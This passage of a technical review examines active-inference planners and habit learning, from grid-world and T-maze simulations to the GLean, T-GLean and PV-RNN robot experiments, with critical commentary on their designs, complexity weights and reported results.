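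In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026), Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues show that the priors aren't enough either, because the agent can still plan as if it will be lucky. They add a correction, due to Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, that cancels free energy's bonus for choosing actions at random. They ran each version for 1,000 episodes in three grid worlds with hidden dangers or rewards. In Frozen Lake, where a scan makes all later observations clearer, the full method succeeded in 96% of episodes, against 50–55% for methods without the observation terms. In RockSample, the agent can use a step to check whether a rock is valuable. The full method scored 4.01 on average, while agents using the other methods walked straight to the exit and scored 1.00. Wumpus World was harder, and the full method succeeded in 41% of episodes, against 24% for the next best method. Most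 of the improvement came from the information terms, and little from the correction for luck.

Two later papers take the idea further. Kouw makes the demand for information explicit by requiring the average information gain of the agent's plans to be at least the entropy of its preferences. The best distribution over plans is then

q(plan) ∝ prior × exp(E(ln p*(x)) + γ × information gain)

where the requirement determines γ. With γ = 1 this is exactly the expected-free-energy agent, and with γ = 0 the agent places no value on information. Seen this way, expected free energy is one member of a family, and its one-to-one exchange rate between information and preference needs a justification of its own.

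Waldeck (2026), in *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing*, studies agents that have yet to learn their model. The usual shortcut treats beliefs about parameters as independent of the imagined observations, which sets novelty to zero. Waldeck gives each imagined step its own copy of the parameter beliefs, which recovers the novelty term. In two grid worlds with a safe route that only an exploring agent could discover, the new planner reached the goal in every episode.

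These comparisons strongly support valuing information over ignoring it, but they give weaker support for expected free energy itself. In Kouw's T-maze, Q-MDP found the reward in only 82% of trials, but it assumes that uncertainty will resolve on its own. None of the studies includes a planner that maximises reward alone while allowing for what it will learn on the way, and the two-move sum above suggests that such a planner would also visit the cue.

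### When discrete active inference maximises reward

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, worked out when an agent that minimises expected free energy also obtains the highest possible average reward. They assume that it already knows the reward function and the probabilities of moving between states. Its preferences must have the form

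p*(s) ∝ exp(k × reward in state s)

with k growing without limit, so that in the end only the best-rewarded states have any preference at all. Under these conditions the standard scheme is optimal when the agent plans one step ahead, but not in general when it plans further.

The standard scheme fails because it scores fixed sequences of actions. Suppose action A leads at random to one of two rooms, and a different button in each room gives a reward of 1, while action B gives a guaranteed reward of 0.6. Any sequence that begins with A and fixes the button in advance succeeds half the time, for an expected reward of 0.5, so the agent prefers B. If the agent could see which room it was in before choosing a button, A would be worth 1.

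A newer version of active inference, sophisticated inference, starts from the last step and works backwards, finding the best action for every state the agent might be in. At each step, it assumes that the agent will act well later. Da Costa and colleagues prove that this matches backward induction, the standard exact method for such problems, and so is optimal over any finite number of steps. They extend the result to agents that don't observe the state directly.

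Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries also built a maze that shows the difference. Visiting its cue sends the agent to a random place, so the right next move depends on where it lands. Over 200 episodes, sophisticated inference succeeded in 94% and the standard scheme in 61%. The standard scheme often skipped the cue because its fixed plans could not use the information it gave.

Raising k makes information for its own sake matter less relative to reward. The information in the rat's cue adds at most ln 2, or about 0.69, to a plan's value, however large the rewards become. The proofs apply in the limit of large k, where this bonus can only break ties between plans with equal expected reward, so an optimal agent visits the cue because of the reward it expects afterwards.

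### Habits as rules learned from planning

Friston and colleagues used the three-armed maze mainly to study habits. Their rat chooses among ten plans and a habit, which is a table of how each state leads to the next, regardless of time or circumstances. The rat fills in this table by counting the transitions its own behaviour produces. It treats the habit as one more hypothesis about what it is doing, and the habit takes over if it explains events better than the plans do. A habit can take hold only if the same response to a state keeps working.

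In the first simulation, with the habit switched off, the food stayed on one side after the first few trials. The rat visited the cue for about 20 trials and then went straight to the food. In another run, the food changed sides after 32 trials, and the rat went to the wrong arm four times before consulting the cue again. This persistence came entirely from what the rat had learned about where food usually is, though it can look like habit.

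With the habit switched on and the food always on the same side, the rat came to visit the cue first out of habit. It kept doing so when the cue was no longer informative, because the habit had formed while the rat still considered both sides equally likely. Friston and colleagues then changed the preferences so that a neutral outcome became the best one. When they did this at trial 48 of 64, the old behaviour continued and grew stronger with repetition, but when they did it at trial 16, before the habit had fully formed, the rat changed its behaviour at once, without first experiencing the devalued outcome.

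In a last pair of runs, the food changed sides at random. Within about 16 trials, the rat formed a habit of going to the cue and then to the arm it indicated. Dynamic programming, which finds the best action for each state on the assumption that the agent knows the state, recommends going straight to the food. A rat that doesn't know where the food is can't follow that recommendation. When the starting position revealed which side the food was on, the rat's habit no longer differed from the dynamic programming solution.

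The simulations reproduce the classic result that habits survive devaluation, but they are illustrations with preferences and starting counts set by hand. Friston and colleagues concede that the theory probably makes no new predictions about behaviour, since any behaviour is optimal under some set of prior beliefs. At the neural level, they do predict that a mildly unpleasant outcome should trigger a burst of dopamine if it resolves uncertainty.

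### Habits as a prior over action sequences

Schwöbel, Marković and Kiebel (2019), in *An Active Inference Perspective on Habit Learning*, make habit a bias on every plan instead of a separate option:

q(plan) ∝ p(plan) × exp(−F(plan))

The prior p(plan) is the habit, and the second factor, the likelihood, measures how well the plan serves the goal. This is the tilted prior again, with a complexity weight of 1. Schwöbel's group introduced a free energy for this purpose in 2018. Millidge and colleagues note that it is equivalent to the free energy of the future, so the goal factor lacks the information bonus in Friston's score.

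The agent learns the prior by counting how often it has chosen each plan, whether or not the plan succeeded. The starting counts determine how readily it forms habits. In an invented example, an agent with two levers has pulled the right one 20 times and has never pulled the left one, and its goal now favours the left by four to one. If each lever's count started at 1, the prior odds for the right lever are 21 to 1, and the agent chooses it with probability 0.84. If each count started at 100, the odds are 120 to 100 and the probability is 0.23.

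The agent can also keep separate habits for separate contexts. It never observes the context, so it has to infer a change from the unexpected presence or absence of rewards.

Schwöbel and colleagues tested the model with and without habit learning on two slot machines for 200 trials. In the stable condition, the chances of winning stayed constant for 100 trials and then suddenly swapped. Both agents identified the context more than 90% of the time, but the habit learner won more often over 100 repetitions of the task because habit made its choices less random. In the other condition, the chances drifted slowly, and the better machine changed after 100 trials. The habit learner did better at first, but it stayed with the wrong machine long after the other agent had switched, because no single result was surprising enough to reveal the change.

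So habit helped when the world changed abruptly and did harm when it changed gradually, a difference that simply comparing stable and changing worlds would miss. In the 2021 journal version, *Balancing control*, Schwöbel and colleagues develop the role of context and propose that habitual tendency alone can explain why individuals differ both in how they learn habits and in how they balance them against goals.

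The two accounts also differ in what a habit stores. Friston's habit maps states to responses, so a single habit can include "go where the cue points". Schwöbel's prior favours whole sequences of actions and can't branch halfway through one, but a strong enough goal can outweigh any prior that isn't zero.

### What the deep-learning versions changed

Like Schwöbel's model, the robots combine habit as a prior with the goal as a likelihood, but they don't list plans. Four actions already allow 4.3 billion plans of 16 steps, and a robot that can move in any direction has infinitely many. Han and colleagues therefore place the prior on the continuous intention z, which also lets habitual and goal-directed behaviour share motor skills. The robots also don't use tables of probabilities, and they have to learn their world model, whereas Friston and colleagues gave their rat accurate knowledge of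 how the maze works.

Some models learn habits by gradient descent instead of by counting transitions. *Habitizing Diffusion Planning for Efficient and Effective Decision Making* describes the complexity term of the loss as aligning habitual behaviour with goal-directed behaviour. Like the rat's record of its own transitions, this term leads habit to imitate what planning has produced. The 2024 robot of Han and colleagues computes its prior from recent views, so it needs no explicit list of contexts. But its habitual tendency is no longer a single number that an experimenter can set in advance, so the robot is harder to compare with an individual person or animal.

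## Experiments with planners trained on demonstrated movements

The simplest way to give a network habits is to train it on recordings of the movements that should count as normal. Matsumoto and Tani trained GLean this way, without rewards or exploration. GLean has no reward-trained policy network to help carry out its plans, so its results depend heavily on the learned prior.

### A prior at every time step

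GLean's network is a predictive-coding-inspired variational recurrent neural network, or PV-RNN. Its deterministic units carry a memory from one step to the next and tend to learn the average course of the recorded movements. Its random units, which form the intention, learn how individual recordings deviate from that average. The network has two or three layers, and the higher layers change more slowly. Each deterministic unit updates its internal state h by

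h_t = (1 − 1/τ) h_{t−1} + (1/τ) × input_t

where the input combines the layer's own previous activity, the activity of the layer above and the current intention. With a time constant τ of 4, a quarter of the state comes from new input at each step, and with a τ of 8 only an eighth does. The slow layers should come to represent the outline of a movement and the fast ones its details.

At the first step, the prior is a fixed normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the complexity term has its own weight. At every later step, the network computes the prior's mean and spread from its memory, so the prior can be narrow where the recordings agree and wide where they diverge, for example at a fork.

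An ordinary feedback controller can turn the predicted joint angles into motor commands, by continually correcting the difference between them and the actual angles.

### Planning paths to two areas

In the first experiment, a point moved across a unit square. Matsumoto and Tani drew the training paths by hand with a mouse. Each path had 30 steps. It started in one corner, reached a fork after about ten steps and then led to one of two goal areas with equal probability. They trained three networks, whose lower layers had a weak (0.00001), intermediate (0.01) or strong (0.2) complexity weight. The upper layer always had half the weight of the lower.

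Each network first produced 60 paths from its prior, without a goal. The share going left was 38% for the weak network, 47% for the intermediate one and 55% for the strong one. With so few paths, none of these clearly differs from an even split. The networks differed more in the shapes of their paths. The weak network's paths were noisy, and the strong network failed to learn how widely the endpoints were spread, especially on the right.

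In another test, the researchers fixed the first intention to the value learned for a training path that ended on the left, and let each network draw all later intentions at random. The strong network went left every time, the intermediate one 70% of the time and the weak one 57%. In the strong network, the first intention had in effect determined the route. In the intermediate network, the KL divergence peaked just before the fork, and some of the weak network's paths switched sides after the fork.

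For the planning test, Matsumoto and Tani took 20 new paths to the same two areas, gave each network the start and end of each path, and repeated the planning ten times. The path error is the root-mean-square difference between the plan and the hand-drawn path.

| Complexity weight | KL divergence from habit | Path error | Miss at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 159.1 | 0.0615 | 0.0000052 |
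| Intermediate | 3.36 | 0.0344 | 0.000078 |
| Strong | 0.17 | 0.0375 | 0.00067 |

The weak network's plans finished closest to the goal but took the noisiest paths, because only the complexity term makes one path score better than another between the first and last steps. Leaving aside the first step, a divergence of 159 at a weight of 0.00001 adds less than 0.002 to the free energy, so the search can distort the whole route to remove a tiny remaining error at the end. The weak network's prior was also noisy, so following it more closely would not have produced a smooth path.

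The strong network's paths, by contrast, resembled the training paths but, according to Matsumoto and Tani, did not reach the specified goals well. They describe the miss as a distance, but then even the largest miss in the table would be less than a thousandth of the square's width, which is hard to call a failure. The figures may be squared errors, in which case the strong network missed by about 0.026.

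Matsumoto and Tani also set ten goals in the gap between the two areas. They tested only the intermediate network on these goals, and its plans turned left at the fork and headed for the left-hand area. They attribute this to the prior, which strongly favours turning left or right over going straight on. But the network had never learned a path that goes straight on, so it might have failed to produce one even without a complexity term. Planning with the same network and a much lower weight on that term would have helped to separate the two explanations.

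### Moving a block

The second experiment used a simulated robot arm with eight joints. The arm had to pick up one of two 5 cm blocks and put it on one of two discs, whose positions varied by a few centimetres between trials. Matsumoto and Tani trained the networks on 120 movements and tested them on 20 others, again planning each one ten times. They then ran the plans in a physics simulator.

| Complexity weight (lowest layer) | KL divergence from habit | Path error | Success | Placing error when successful |
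|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (0.0004) | 12.48 | 0.0387 | 51.5% | 1.74 cm |
| Intermediate (0.0008) | 4.64 | 0.0230 | 86.0% | 1.52 cm |
| Strong (0.002) | 2.35 | 0.0242 | 60.5% | 2.02 cm |

The weights differ far less here than in the first experiment, yet halving the intermediate weight or multiplying it by 2.5 reduced the success rate by at least 25 percentage points. The intermediate and strong networks have almost the same path errors. Small errors can make the task fail because the gripper has to be in exactly the right place when it closes, and it closes in the middle of the movement, where the free energy contains no comparison with an observation.

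The weak network's plans predicted the closest finish of the three networks, but in the simulator the block ended up farther from the centre of the disc than with the intermediate network. Matsumoto and Tani's explanation is that an arm that grips a block off-centre will probably put it down off-centre too. A planner with a weak penalty can reduce the predicted final miss without improving the movement.

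### Comparison with a forward model

Matsumoto and Tani then compared the intermediate network with two others that had the same layers of deterministic units. The first had random units only at the initial step, so a single intention determined the whole movement. The second was a forward model with no random units that predicted the next sensation from the present sensation and posture. With this model, the planner searched directly for a sequence of postures.

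| Network | Path error of the plan | Error one step ahead | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLean, intermediate weight | 0.0230 | 0.0086 | 86% |
| Random initial state only | 0.0257 | 0.0107 | 68% |
| Forward model | 0.1504 | 0.0119 | 0% |

The one-step prediction errors come from a separate test in which the networks followed recorded movements. The forward model's error in that test was about 40% larger than GLean's, but the path error of its plans was more than six times as large. Matsumoto and Tani conclude that poor prediction wasn't the main problem. They suspect the problem lay in the search, which had no prior to keep it to familiar combinations of postures.

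This explanation is plausible and fits the results, but they don't prove it. The test one step ahead used only familiar movements, whereas a plan feeds the model's predictions back into it for 80 steps, so small errors could accumulate even in a sensible plan. The forward model was also a weak baseline because it had no penalty for jerky movement, high torque or long routes. Engineers usually add one, and Tani's 1996 robot had a penalty for distance. A forward model with such a penalty, or with one for unfamiliar posture sequences, would have been a better test of whether the prior has to be over intentions.

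GLean's advantage over the network with a random initial state depends on tuning. At both the weak and the strong weight, GLean succeeded less often than that network. Matsumoto and Tani found the best weight by trial and error, and the 86% comes from the same 20 test movements on which they compared the weights. Choosing the best of three results like this tends to overstate how well the chosen weight works. Their preliminary work suggested that the weight matters less when there is plenty of training data.

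### Training weight and planning weight

Neither experiment isolates the effect of the complexity term on planning, because each network used the same weight for that term in training and planning. The weak, intermediate and strong networks therefore differed in both their priors and the penalty for deviating from them. The weak network's noisy plans could come from its noisy prior, the small penalty or both. The ten repetitions can't separate these causes because they repeated only the planning.

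A cleaner experiment would train one set of networks and change the weight only during planning. Matsumoto and Tani mentioned such a mismatch between training and planning as a possible model of choking, when skilled athletes perform badly under pressure, but they left it for later work. Tani's group changed the weight in this way in 2023, using a new version of the planner that it had developed for a real robot.

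### Goals without an endpoint

GLean can only aim at a state to be reached at a fixed time, but some goals are activities, such as going for a run with no destination. In *Goal-Directed Planning and Goal Understanding by Extended Active Inference*, Matsumoto, Ohata and colleagues (2022) therefore gave the network another output, which represents the goal of the current movement at every step. The goal consists of a category, such as "reach" or "circle clockwise", and where necessary a position. They call the model T-GLean, after teleology, the explanation of actions by their purposes.

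T-GLean plans by searching for intentions under which this output matches the desired goal at every future step. The goal is therefore a label rather than a desired observation, and every training movement carried such a label. This makes T-GLean closer to goal-conditioned learning than Han and colleagues' maze experiments, in which the robot never practised with goals. However, T-GLean still treats the label as something the intentions must explain, rather than as an input.

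T-GLean also plans while it moves. It divides time into a past window and a future window. In the past window it fits the intentions to what the sensors recorded, and in the future window it fits them to the goal, with the complexity term applying in both. After each movement, both windows shift forward by one step. The network also estimates when it will arrive, so nobody has to fix the time beforehand. (Matsumoto and colleagues call the sum over the future window "expected free energy", but it contains no term for gaining information.)

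A simulated agent had to get past an obstacle to reach a goal on the far side. Matsumoto and colleagues trained five networks on each of four sets of paths, which contained 25, 13, 7 or 4 paths. With seven or more paths, the agent reached new goal positions reliably. After training on 25 reaching paths and only two circular ones, it missed new reaching goals by about 3% of the range of goal positions. When the task was to circle the obstacle, it deviated from the demonstrated circuit by about 3% of the range of the data.

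Another test shows that free energy by itself does not favour efficient plans. The training paths included short and long routes to similar places, and the planner chose the short route about half the time, which was its share in training. Matsumoto and colleagues then added a cost:

time cost = 0.1 × Σ t × P(arrival at step t), summed over the planning window

For example, a route of 39 steps has a cost about 0.5 lower than one of 44 steps. With this term, the planner chose the shorter route more than 90% of the time. The complexity term cannot produce this preference, because both routes were equally habitual.

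### Inferring another agent's goal

T-GLean can also run the inference in reverse, from an observed movement to its goal. The network fits intentions to the movement, and those intentions predict the goal. Infants about a year old make such inferences in psychological experiments, which partly inspired the design.

Habit also influences this inference. Before the observed agent had moved, the network predicted that it would go to a goal position, since 25 of the 27 training paths did so. An agent that was going to circle the obstacle looked much like one heading to a goal position until step 22. The network kept its first prediction for a while after that, and its free energy rose, then fell when it switched to the correct goal. When the observed agent changed its goal repeatedly, the network followed the changes, but its predictions of the path became unstable towards the end.

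### The humanoid robot

Matsumoto and colleagues then used Torobo, a humanoid robot. The network controlled 14 joints in the arms and hips, and planned in real time with 100 rounds of adjustment per step. Torobo had to pick up a red cylinder with both hands and either put it at a given place on a platform or swing it up and down. The training set contained 120 placing and 80 swinging movements.

Over ten trials, the cylinder ended up about 10% of the data range away from the requested place. If that range is the full 42 cm of the platform, the typical miss was about 4 cm. Swinging was more accurate and deviated by 1.5% from the nearest training movement over three starting positions. Matsumoto and colleagues attribute the larger placement error mainly to imprecise tracking of the cylinder at the far edge of the workspace.

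When a person moved the cylinder and Torobo only watched, the network correctly recognised swinging in all five trials and placing in three out of five. When the person did not closely imitate the robot's own movements, free energy rose and the inference became unreliable. The trials show that the method runs on a real robot in real time, but they are too few to give reliable success rates. Matsumoto and colleagues did not run another planner on the same tasks.

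The robot's vision was also greatly simplified. A separate program found the cylinder and turned the head towards it, and the network received only the two head angles. *Scalable predictive processing framework for multitask caregiving robots* (2025) describes a larger network of the same type, with the same weighted free energy, that needs no separate program to extract features from the sensors.

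### Goals given as sentences

In *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action*, Vijayaraghavan, Queißer and colleagues (2024) trained a network on a robot arm's movements and camera images, labelled with sentences such as "put green on blue". Five colours and eight actions gave 40 combinations. The network then had to plan for combinations that were not in its training data, such as a familiar action with a block of a different colour.

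The planner handled combinations of colour and action left out of its training better when that training was more varied. With many colours and actions, training on 60% of the combinations was enough for good results on the rest, while 40% was too few in every condition. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues compared the plans with recorded movements but did not carry them out on the arm.

In most failures, the network planned a competent movement for the wrong task, such as moving a block of the wrong colour. Similarly, the earlier GLean plan for a goal between the two areas followed a familiar route to somewhere else. Such mistakes are hard to see in the average error, because a movement for the wrong block can be very similar to the correct movement.

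### Changing the weight after training

Matsumoto, Ohata and Tani (2023), in *Incremental Learning of Goal-Directed Actions in a Dynamic Environment by a Robot*, studied the complexity weight again, using Torobo and a similar placing task. They first varied the weight in training and planning together, as in 2020, but more carefully. At each of three weights for the lower layer (0.1, 1 and 10), they trained ten networks, discarded the three with the highest and the three with the lowest training loss, and tested the remaining four.

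The networks with a weight of 0.1 placed the object much less accurately than the others. Weights of 1 and 10 gave similar results, with 1 slightly ahead. At a weight of 10, the robot sometimes ignored its sensors or its goal. It pushed the object to where it expected to grasp it, or carried it to an entirely different place. (A new way of computing the accuracy term makes these weights incomparable with those of 2020.)

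Next, Matsumoto and colleagues took the four networks trained at a weight of 1 and changed only the planning weight, setting it to 0.2 or 5 in either the past or the future window. They also disturbed the task, either by having a person move the object just before the robot grasped it or by changing the goal after the robot had put the object down.

Moving the object roughly tripled the final error, and none of the changes in weight had a significant effect. Results for the changed goal were broadly similar, though very slightly better with a lower weight in the future window. The prior a network learns may therefore matter more than the penalty for leaving it during planning, at least within the range of weights tested.

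However, the tasks were poorly suited to revealing an effect of the planning weight. When the object moved, the robot learned of it late and occasionally pushed the object by accident before then. When the goal changed, the robot had to grasp the object a second time, which no training movement included and which changing the weight was unlikely to make possible. Matsumoto and colleagues did not vary the weight in the undisturbed task, where the plans were otherwise good, and never set it to zero.

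Further training solved both problems. A person guided the robot's arms through three examples of each disturbed task. The network trained on these examples and on movements generated from its own prior, so that it would not forget what it had already learned. These six examples were enough to bring its accuracy on the disturbed tasks nearly back to the undisturbed level, and it performed the original task as well as before. Han and colleagues proposed this kind of further learning for goals outside habit, but here a person provided the missing experience.

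Oyama, Sawada and Tani (2026), in *Predictive-Coding-Based Autonomous Regulation of Internally Generated and Externally Coupled Processing*, also changed the weight of trained networks, but in a task without a goal. One of the researchers moved Torobo's arms by hand while the network tried to continue a movement of its own. The network had been trained at a weight of 0.01, and the program now switched the weight between 1 and 0.01. A large error in accounting for the last 100 steps made a switch to 0.01 likely, and a small error made a return to 1 likely.

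When the person kept to one familiar movement, the intentions stayed close to the prior at the high weight and moved much further from it at the low weight. The error in predicting the next step fell from 0.33 to 0.12. The excess torque in the robot's joints, a measure of how much the robot and the person worked against each other, fell from 6.9 to 3.6 newton metres. With less regular movements, the torque fell only from 13.1 to 10.9 newton metres.

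These averages over four networks agree with the theory, but they probably exaggerate the effect of the weight. The program switched away from the high weight because errors had become large, so the high-weight periods include the build-up of error that triggered the switch. Runs with the weight fixed at each value would avoid this problem.

### Habits that shape their own training

GLean learned from recordings made in advance. In *Free-Energy-Gated Plasticity for Real-Time Online Motor Learning in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a PV-RNN starts with random connections and learns while a person moves the robot. The robot's own movements then affect the data it learns from next.

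In *Bidirectional Tutoring for Developmental Motor Learning in Robots*, Fukushima and Tani (2026) measured how much this matters, although they trained the network between lessons rather than during them. The robot Torobo had to fetch a cylinder from a random position and return it to the centre. It had ten lessons, each with the cylinder in a different position. In one-way lessons, a tutor moved the robot's passive arms through the whole task. In two-way lessons, the robot tried the task itself and the tutor corrected it by hand when necessary. The first lesson was the same for both.

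After ten lessons, the robot succeeded in 90% of tests at new positions with two-way tutoring and 10% with one-way tutoring, with errors of up to about 6.5 cm allowed. With a limit of about 4.4 cm, the figures were 77% and 10%. One-way demonstrations varied widely in shape and timing. In two-way lessons, the robot's existing habits produced most of the movement and the tutor mainly changed the part that depended on the cylinder's position, so each new example was consistent with the earlier ones. The tutor also needed less force as the lessons went on.

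The tutor was one of the experimenters and knew which condition was which, so Fukushima and Tani repeated the comparison with a second network as the tutor. Two-way lessons again led to more consistent movements and more stable learning. However, such lessons could also preserve a poor habit that the tutor doesn't correct, because the robot would keep repeating it in its own training examples.

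## Experiments with planners that also learn from reward

GLean and its successors learned from movements that a person drew, recorded or guided by hand. The maze robots of Han and colleagues instead learn by trial and error, with reward strengthening the movements that work, so nobody has to demonstrate the task. They also don't need to be given an inverse model, which works out the motor command for a desired position, because their policy network turns intentions directly into movements.

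The drawback is that trial and error takes far more experience. The recordings for Matsumoto and Tani's simulated arm totalled 9,600 steps. The 2023 maze robot needed 400,000 steps for what looks like an easier task, and someone still had to decide what to reward.

### The 2021 maze

Han and colleagues first tried combining planning with learning from reward on a simulated ball in a maze with obstacles. Four cameras on the ball always faced north, east, south and west, so the view depended only on the ball's location. Each trial began at a random place in the middle of the maze. The rewarded corner was either the south-east or the north-west one. Reaching it earned 100 points, and each collision subtracted 2.5.

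When the planner received the view from the centre of one corner, the robot went straight there instead of trying both corners in turn. It still moved smoothly around the obstacles, as it had learned to do from reward.

Han and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. Their evidence for goal-directed planning consists of plotted paths from one example agent. They give a learning curve for habitual behaviour but no success rate for reaching goals. Both goals were corners that the robot already visited routinely, so the planner only had to choose which to visit first.

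### Five goals in the T-maze

Han and colleagues give numerical success rates only for the 2023 experiment. They trained 32 robots from different random starting weights and gave each robot six trials with every goal, for a total of 192 trials per goal. The failure counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Goal | Success rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the place shown in a picture | 97.9% | 4 |
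| See more of a colour (left exit correct) | 97.4% | 5 |
| See more of a colour (right exit correct) | 100% | 0 |
| See less of a colour (left exit correct) | 99.5% | 1 |
| See less of a colour (right exit correct) | 100% | 0 |

A robot that ignored the goal and used both exits equally often would pass the colour tests about half the time, so the planner clearly works. But the figures are a little less precise than they look, because with a fixed start and no noise in the movements, one robot's six trials are nearly the same trial repeated. All five failures in the second row could come from a single robot.

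For the colour goals, Han and colleagues counted a trial as a success if the robot left by the correct exit, however much of the colour it saw on the way. Each colour test therefore required one choice between left and right. The robot mostly had to select one of two habitual behaviours, although OIST describes it as combining them to reach goals.

### Keeping two habits alive

The planner can select between two habits only if the robot still has both, so Han and colleagues also tested what preserves variety. They measured efficiency as 1 divided by the average number of steps to an exit. They measured diversity by counting how often the robot used the left and right exits and dividing the smaller count by the larger, so a robot that used one exit 40 times and the other 20 times would score 0.5.

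Han and colleagues compared the full network with three reduced versions, again with 32 robots each and 60 test trials per robot. The first version had no randomness in the intention, and so no prior and no complexity term. The second did not predict camera images. In the third, the hindsight intention neither predicted the next image nor depended on it. They conclude that all three components are crucial for habits that are both varied and efficient.

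Part of the result for the version without randomness follows from its design. When the movements have no noise either, a robot that always starts from the same place must follow the same path every time, so its diversity is zero. Han and colleagues also ran the comparison with noisy movements, which is fairer. The next image probably helps because it shows the network which way the robot went. Without it, the hindsight intention would contain little information to distinguish a left run from a right run, and the policy network could not learn to connect intentions with directions.

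Han and colleagues also trained robots with complexity weights of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. A weight of 100 gave the best combination of efficiency and diversity, and very large weights produced robots that nearly always used the same exit. A likely reason is that a heavy weight pushes every hindsight intention towards the prior until it contains no information about direction, and the policy network then learns not to use it. A planner could hardly steer such a robot, because changing the intention would no longer change the exit. But they measured only habitual behaviour in this comparison, so the weight's effect on success with goals remains unknown.

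### Mixing habit with the goal

In 2021 and 2023 the experimenters decided when the robot should follow a goal and when it should act from habit. The 2024 robot combines the two by itself. Averaging the two movements would be a poor method, as Han and colleagues had already pointed out, because halfway between left and right at the junction of a T-maze is a wall. The robot averages the intentions instead and gives more weight to the more precise one:

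mixed intention = (w_p z_p + w_q z_q) / (w_p + w_q), with w = 1/σ²

Here z_p is the habitual intention, z_q is the goal-directed one, and σ is the standard deviation of each. The habitual ratio, w_p / (w_p + w_q), is the share of the weight that goes to habit. The precision of the mix is the sum of the two precisions, so the mix is always narrower than either intention alone.

In an invented example with a single intention, habit favours the left exit at −1, but the goal requires the right exit at +1. Practice then narrows the habit.

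| Habit's standard deviation | Goal's standard deviation | Habitual ratio | Mixed intention | Standard deviation of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.2 | +0.6 | 0.089 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.071 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.045 |

The middle row shows that averaging intentions doesn't by itself keep the robot from hitting the wall. An intention of 0 is safe only if the policy network turns it into a sensible movement, and the network trains on hindsight intentions, not on mixtures. The robot recomputes the mix at every step, so a slight drift to one side will often lead it to commit to that side, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

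Han and colleagues justify the formula by noting that it minimises the variance of the combined value. This assumes that the two intentions have independent errors and estimate the same quantity. Neither assumption holds, because the planner computes the goal-directed intention from the habitual prior, and the two intentions point to different exits after a change of goal.

The formula also doesn't account for disagreement between the two intentions. If both have a standard deviation of 0.07, the mix has a standard deviation of 0.049, whether they agree perfectly or lead to opposite exits. Han and colleagues reply that training widens both distributions when their means lie far apart, but this widening comes too late for the first trials after a change.

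### Applying the prior twice

The effect of counting the prior again in the mix is easiest to see when all the distributions are Gaussian and the search runs to its end. The mix then multiplies the best plan by the prior once more:

p(z) × p(z) p(x | z)^(1/β) = [p(z) p(x | z)^(1/(2β))]²

The expression in square brackets is the best plan for a complexity weight of 2β. Squaring it halves its variance without moving its peak. So a robot that plans with a weight of 0.1 and acts on the mix goes where it would have gone with a weight of 0.2, but with more confidence than either calculation supports. This changes the plan only mildly, and halving the weight would cancel the change.

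In the same ideal case, habit can never have more than half the weight. The plan's precision is the prior's precision plus whatever the goal picture adds, so a completed search always produces an intention at least as narrow as the habitual one. In the bottom row of the table, habit has 80% of the weight, which requires the goal-directed intention to be wider than the habitual one. This can happen if the goal error has a less regular shape than in the example, or if the search stops early.

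The 2024 search stops early when the mix is as narrow as in the bottom row (the threshold is 0.05), which can reduce computation by a factor of up to 16. Han and colleagues say this explains why people stop consulting a map once they know the way home from work. They found similar results with other thresholds.

The rule saves computation at the right times as long as the goal agrees with habit, because a confident habit then needs little correction. When the goal has just changed, the habit is equally confident but wrong, and the planner stops before it has properly searched for an alternative. Also checking how well the predicted view matches the goal would avoid this and add almost no computation, since the planner has already computed the match to rank its candidates.

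### From planning to habit

Han and colleagues combined planning with learning from reward to simulate how practice turns deliberate behaviour into habit. After a period of random exploration, fifty robots with different random seeds learned in a T-maze where the left exit gave 1,000 points and the right one 500. The program takes its goal pictures from the place with the highest reward, so all the pictures showed the view from the left exit.

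The robots learned to go left. As they practised, the habitual intention narrowed faster than the goal-directed one, so the habitual ratio rose and the planner needed fewer generations per movement. Nobody programmed the ratio to rise. Han and colleagues suggest that as movements become more predictable, deriving them directly from what the robot sees becomes easier, and probably more accurate, than searching for them.

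The unchanging goal probably contributed too. When every run ends at the left exit, later views add little information that the network could not predict from the present one. The hindsight intentions then hardly vary between runs, and the complexity term trains the prior to match them. If this is right, training with varied goals should keep habitual behaviour varied. In another experiment in the same work, both exits gave equal reward and the goal pictures alternated at random between them. The robots' purely habitual behaviour continued to include both exits, which fits this prediction.

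The 2023 robot's prior never changed, so it needed an extra network to turn a recurring goal into a habit. Han and colleagues trained that network on only ten runs to the right-hand exit, and the robot then went right in all 30 test trials. The 2024 learned prior has a similar effect without a separate training stage.

### Devaluing the left exit

Han and colleagues imitated the psychologists' test for habit. They trained groups of 50 robots for 40,000, 80,000, 160,000 or 320,000 steps, then cut the reward at the left exit to zero, which made the right exit the best one, and switched the goal picture to the view from the right exit. They recorded which exit each robot used in each of the next two trials.

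Robots with 40,000 or 80,000 steps of training shifted significantly from the left exit to the right. After 160,000 or 320,000 steps, the shift was smaller. The longer-trained robots had a narrower habitual intention and a higher habitual ratio, as the theory requires. Some robots set off towards the left exit and then turned round. Han and colleagues compare this to human behaviour.

Part of this contrast comes from the design. The program changed the goal picture at once and left the habit alone, so the goal-directed side of the robot was up to date from the first trial, whereas an animal has to work out that its action produces an outcome it no longer wants. The simulation also shows an effect of training length, because the same instant change of goal had less influence on robots with more practice.

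Habit could have caused that effect in three ways, because a narrower prior strengthens the complexity term, gives habit more weight in the mix and stops the search sooner. Han and colleagues emphasise the weight in the mix, but their comparison changes all three at once. They could have separated the three by letting the same trained robots act on the goal-directed intention alone, with and without early stopping.

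Forgetting is another possibility. The robot's memory holds at most 8,192 sequences of up to 60 steps, and new ones replace the oldest. Each sequence is probably one trial, since trials also last at most 60 steps. If a practised robot needed about 15 steps per trial, it would complete roughly 5,300 trials in 80,000 steps and 10,700 in 160,000. Its memory would still contain some random exploration after the shorter training, but the longer training would have replaced all of it with runs that mostly ended on the left.

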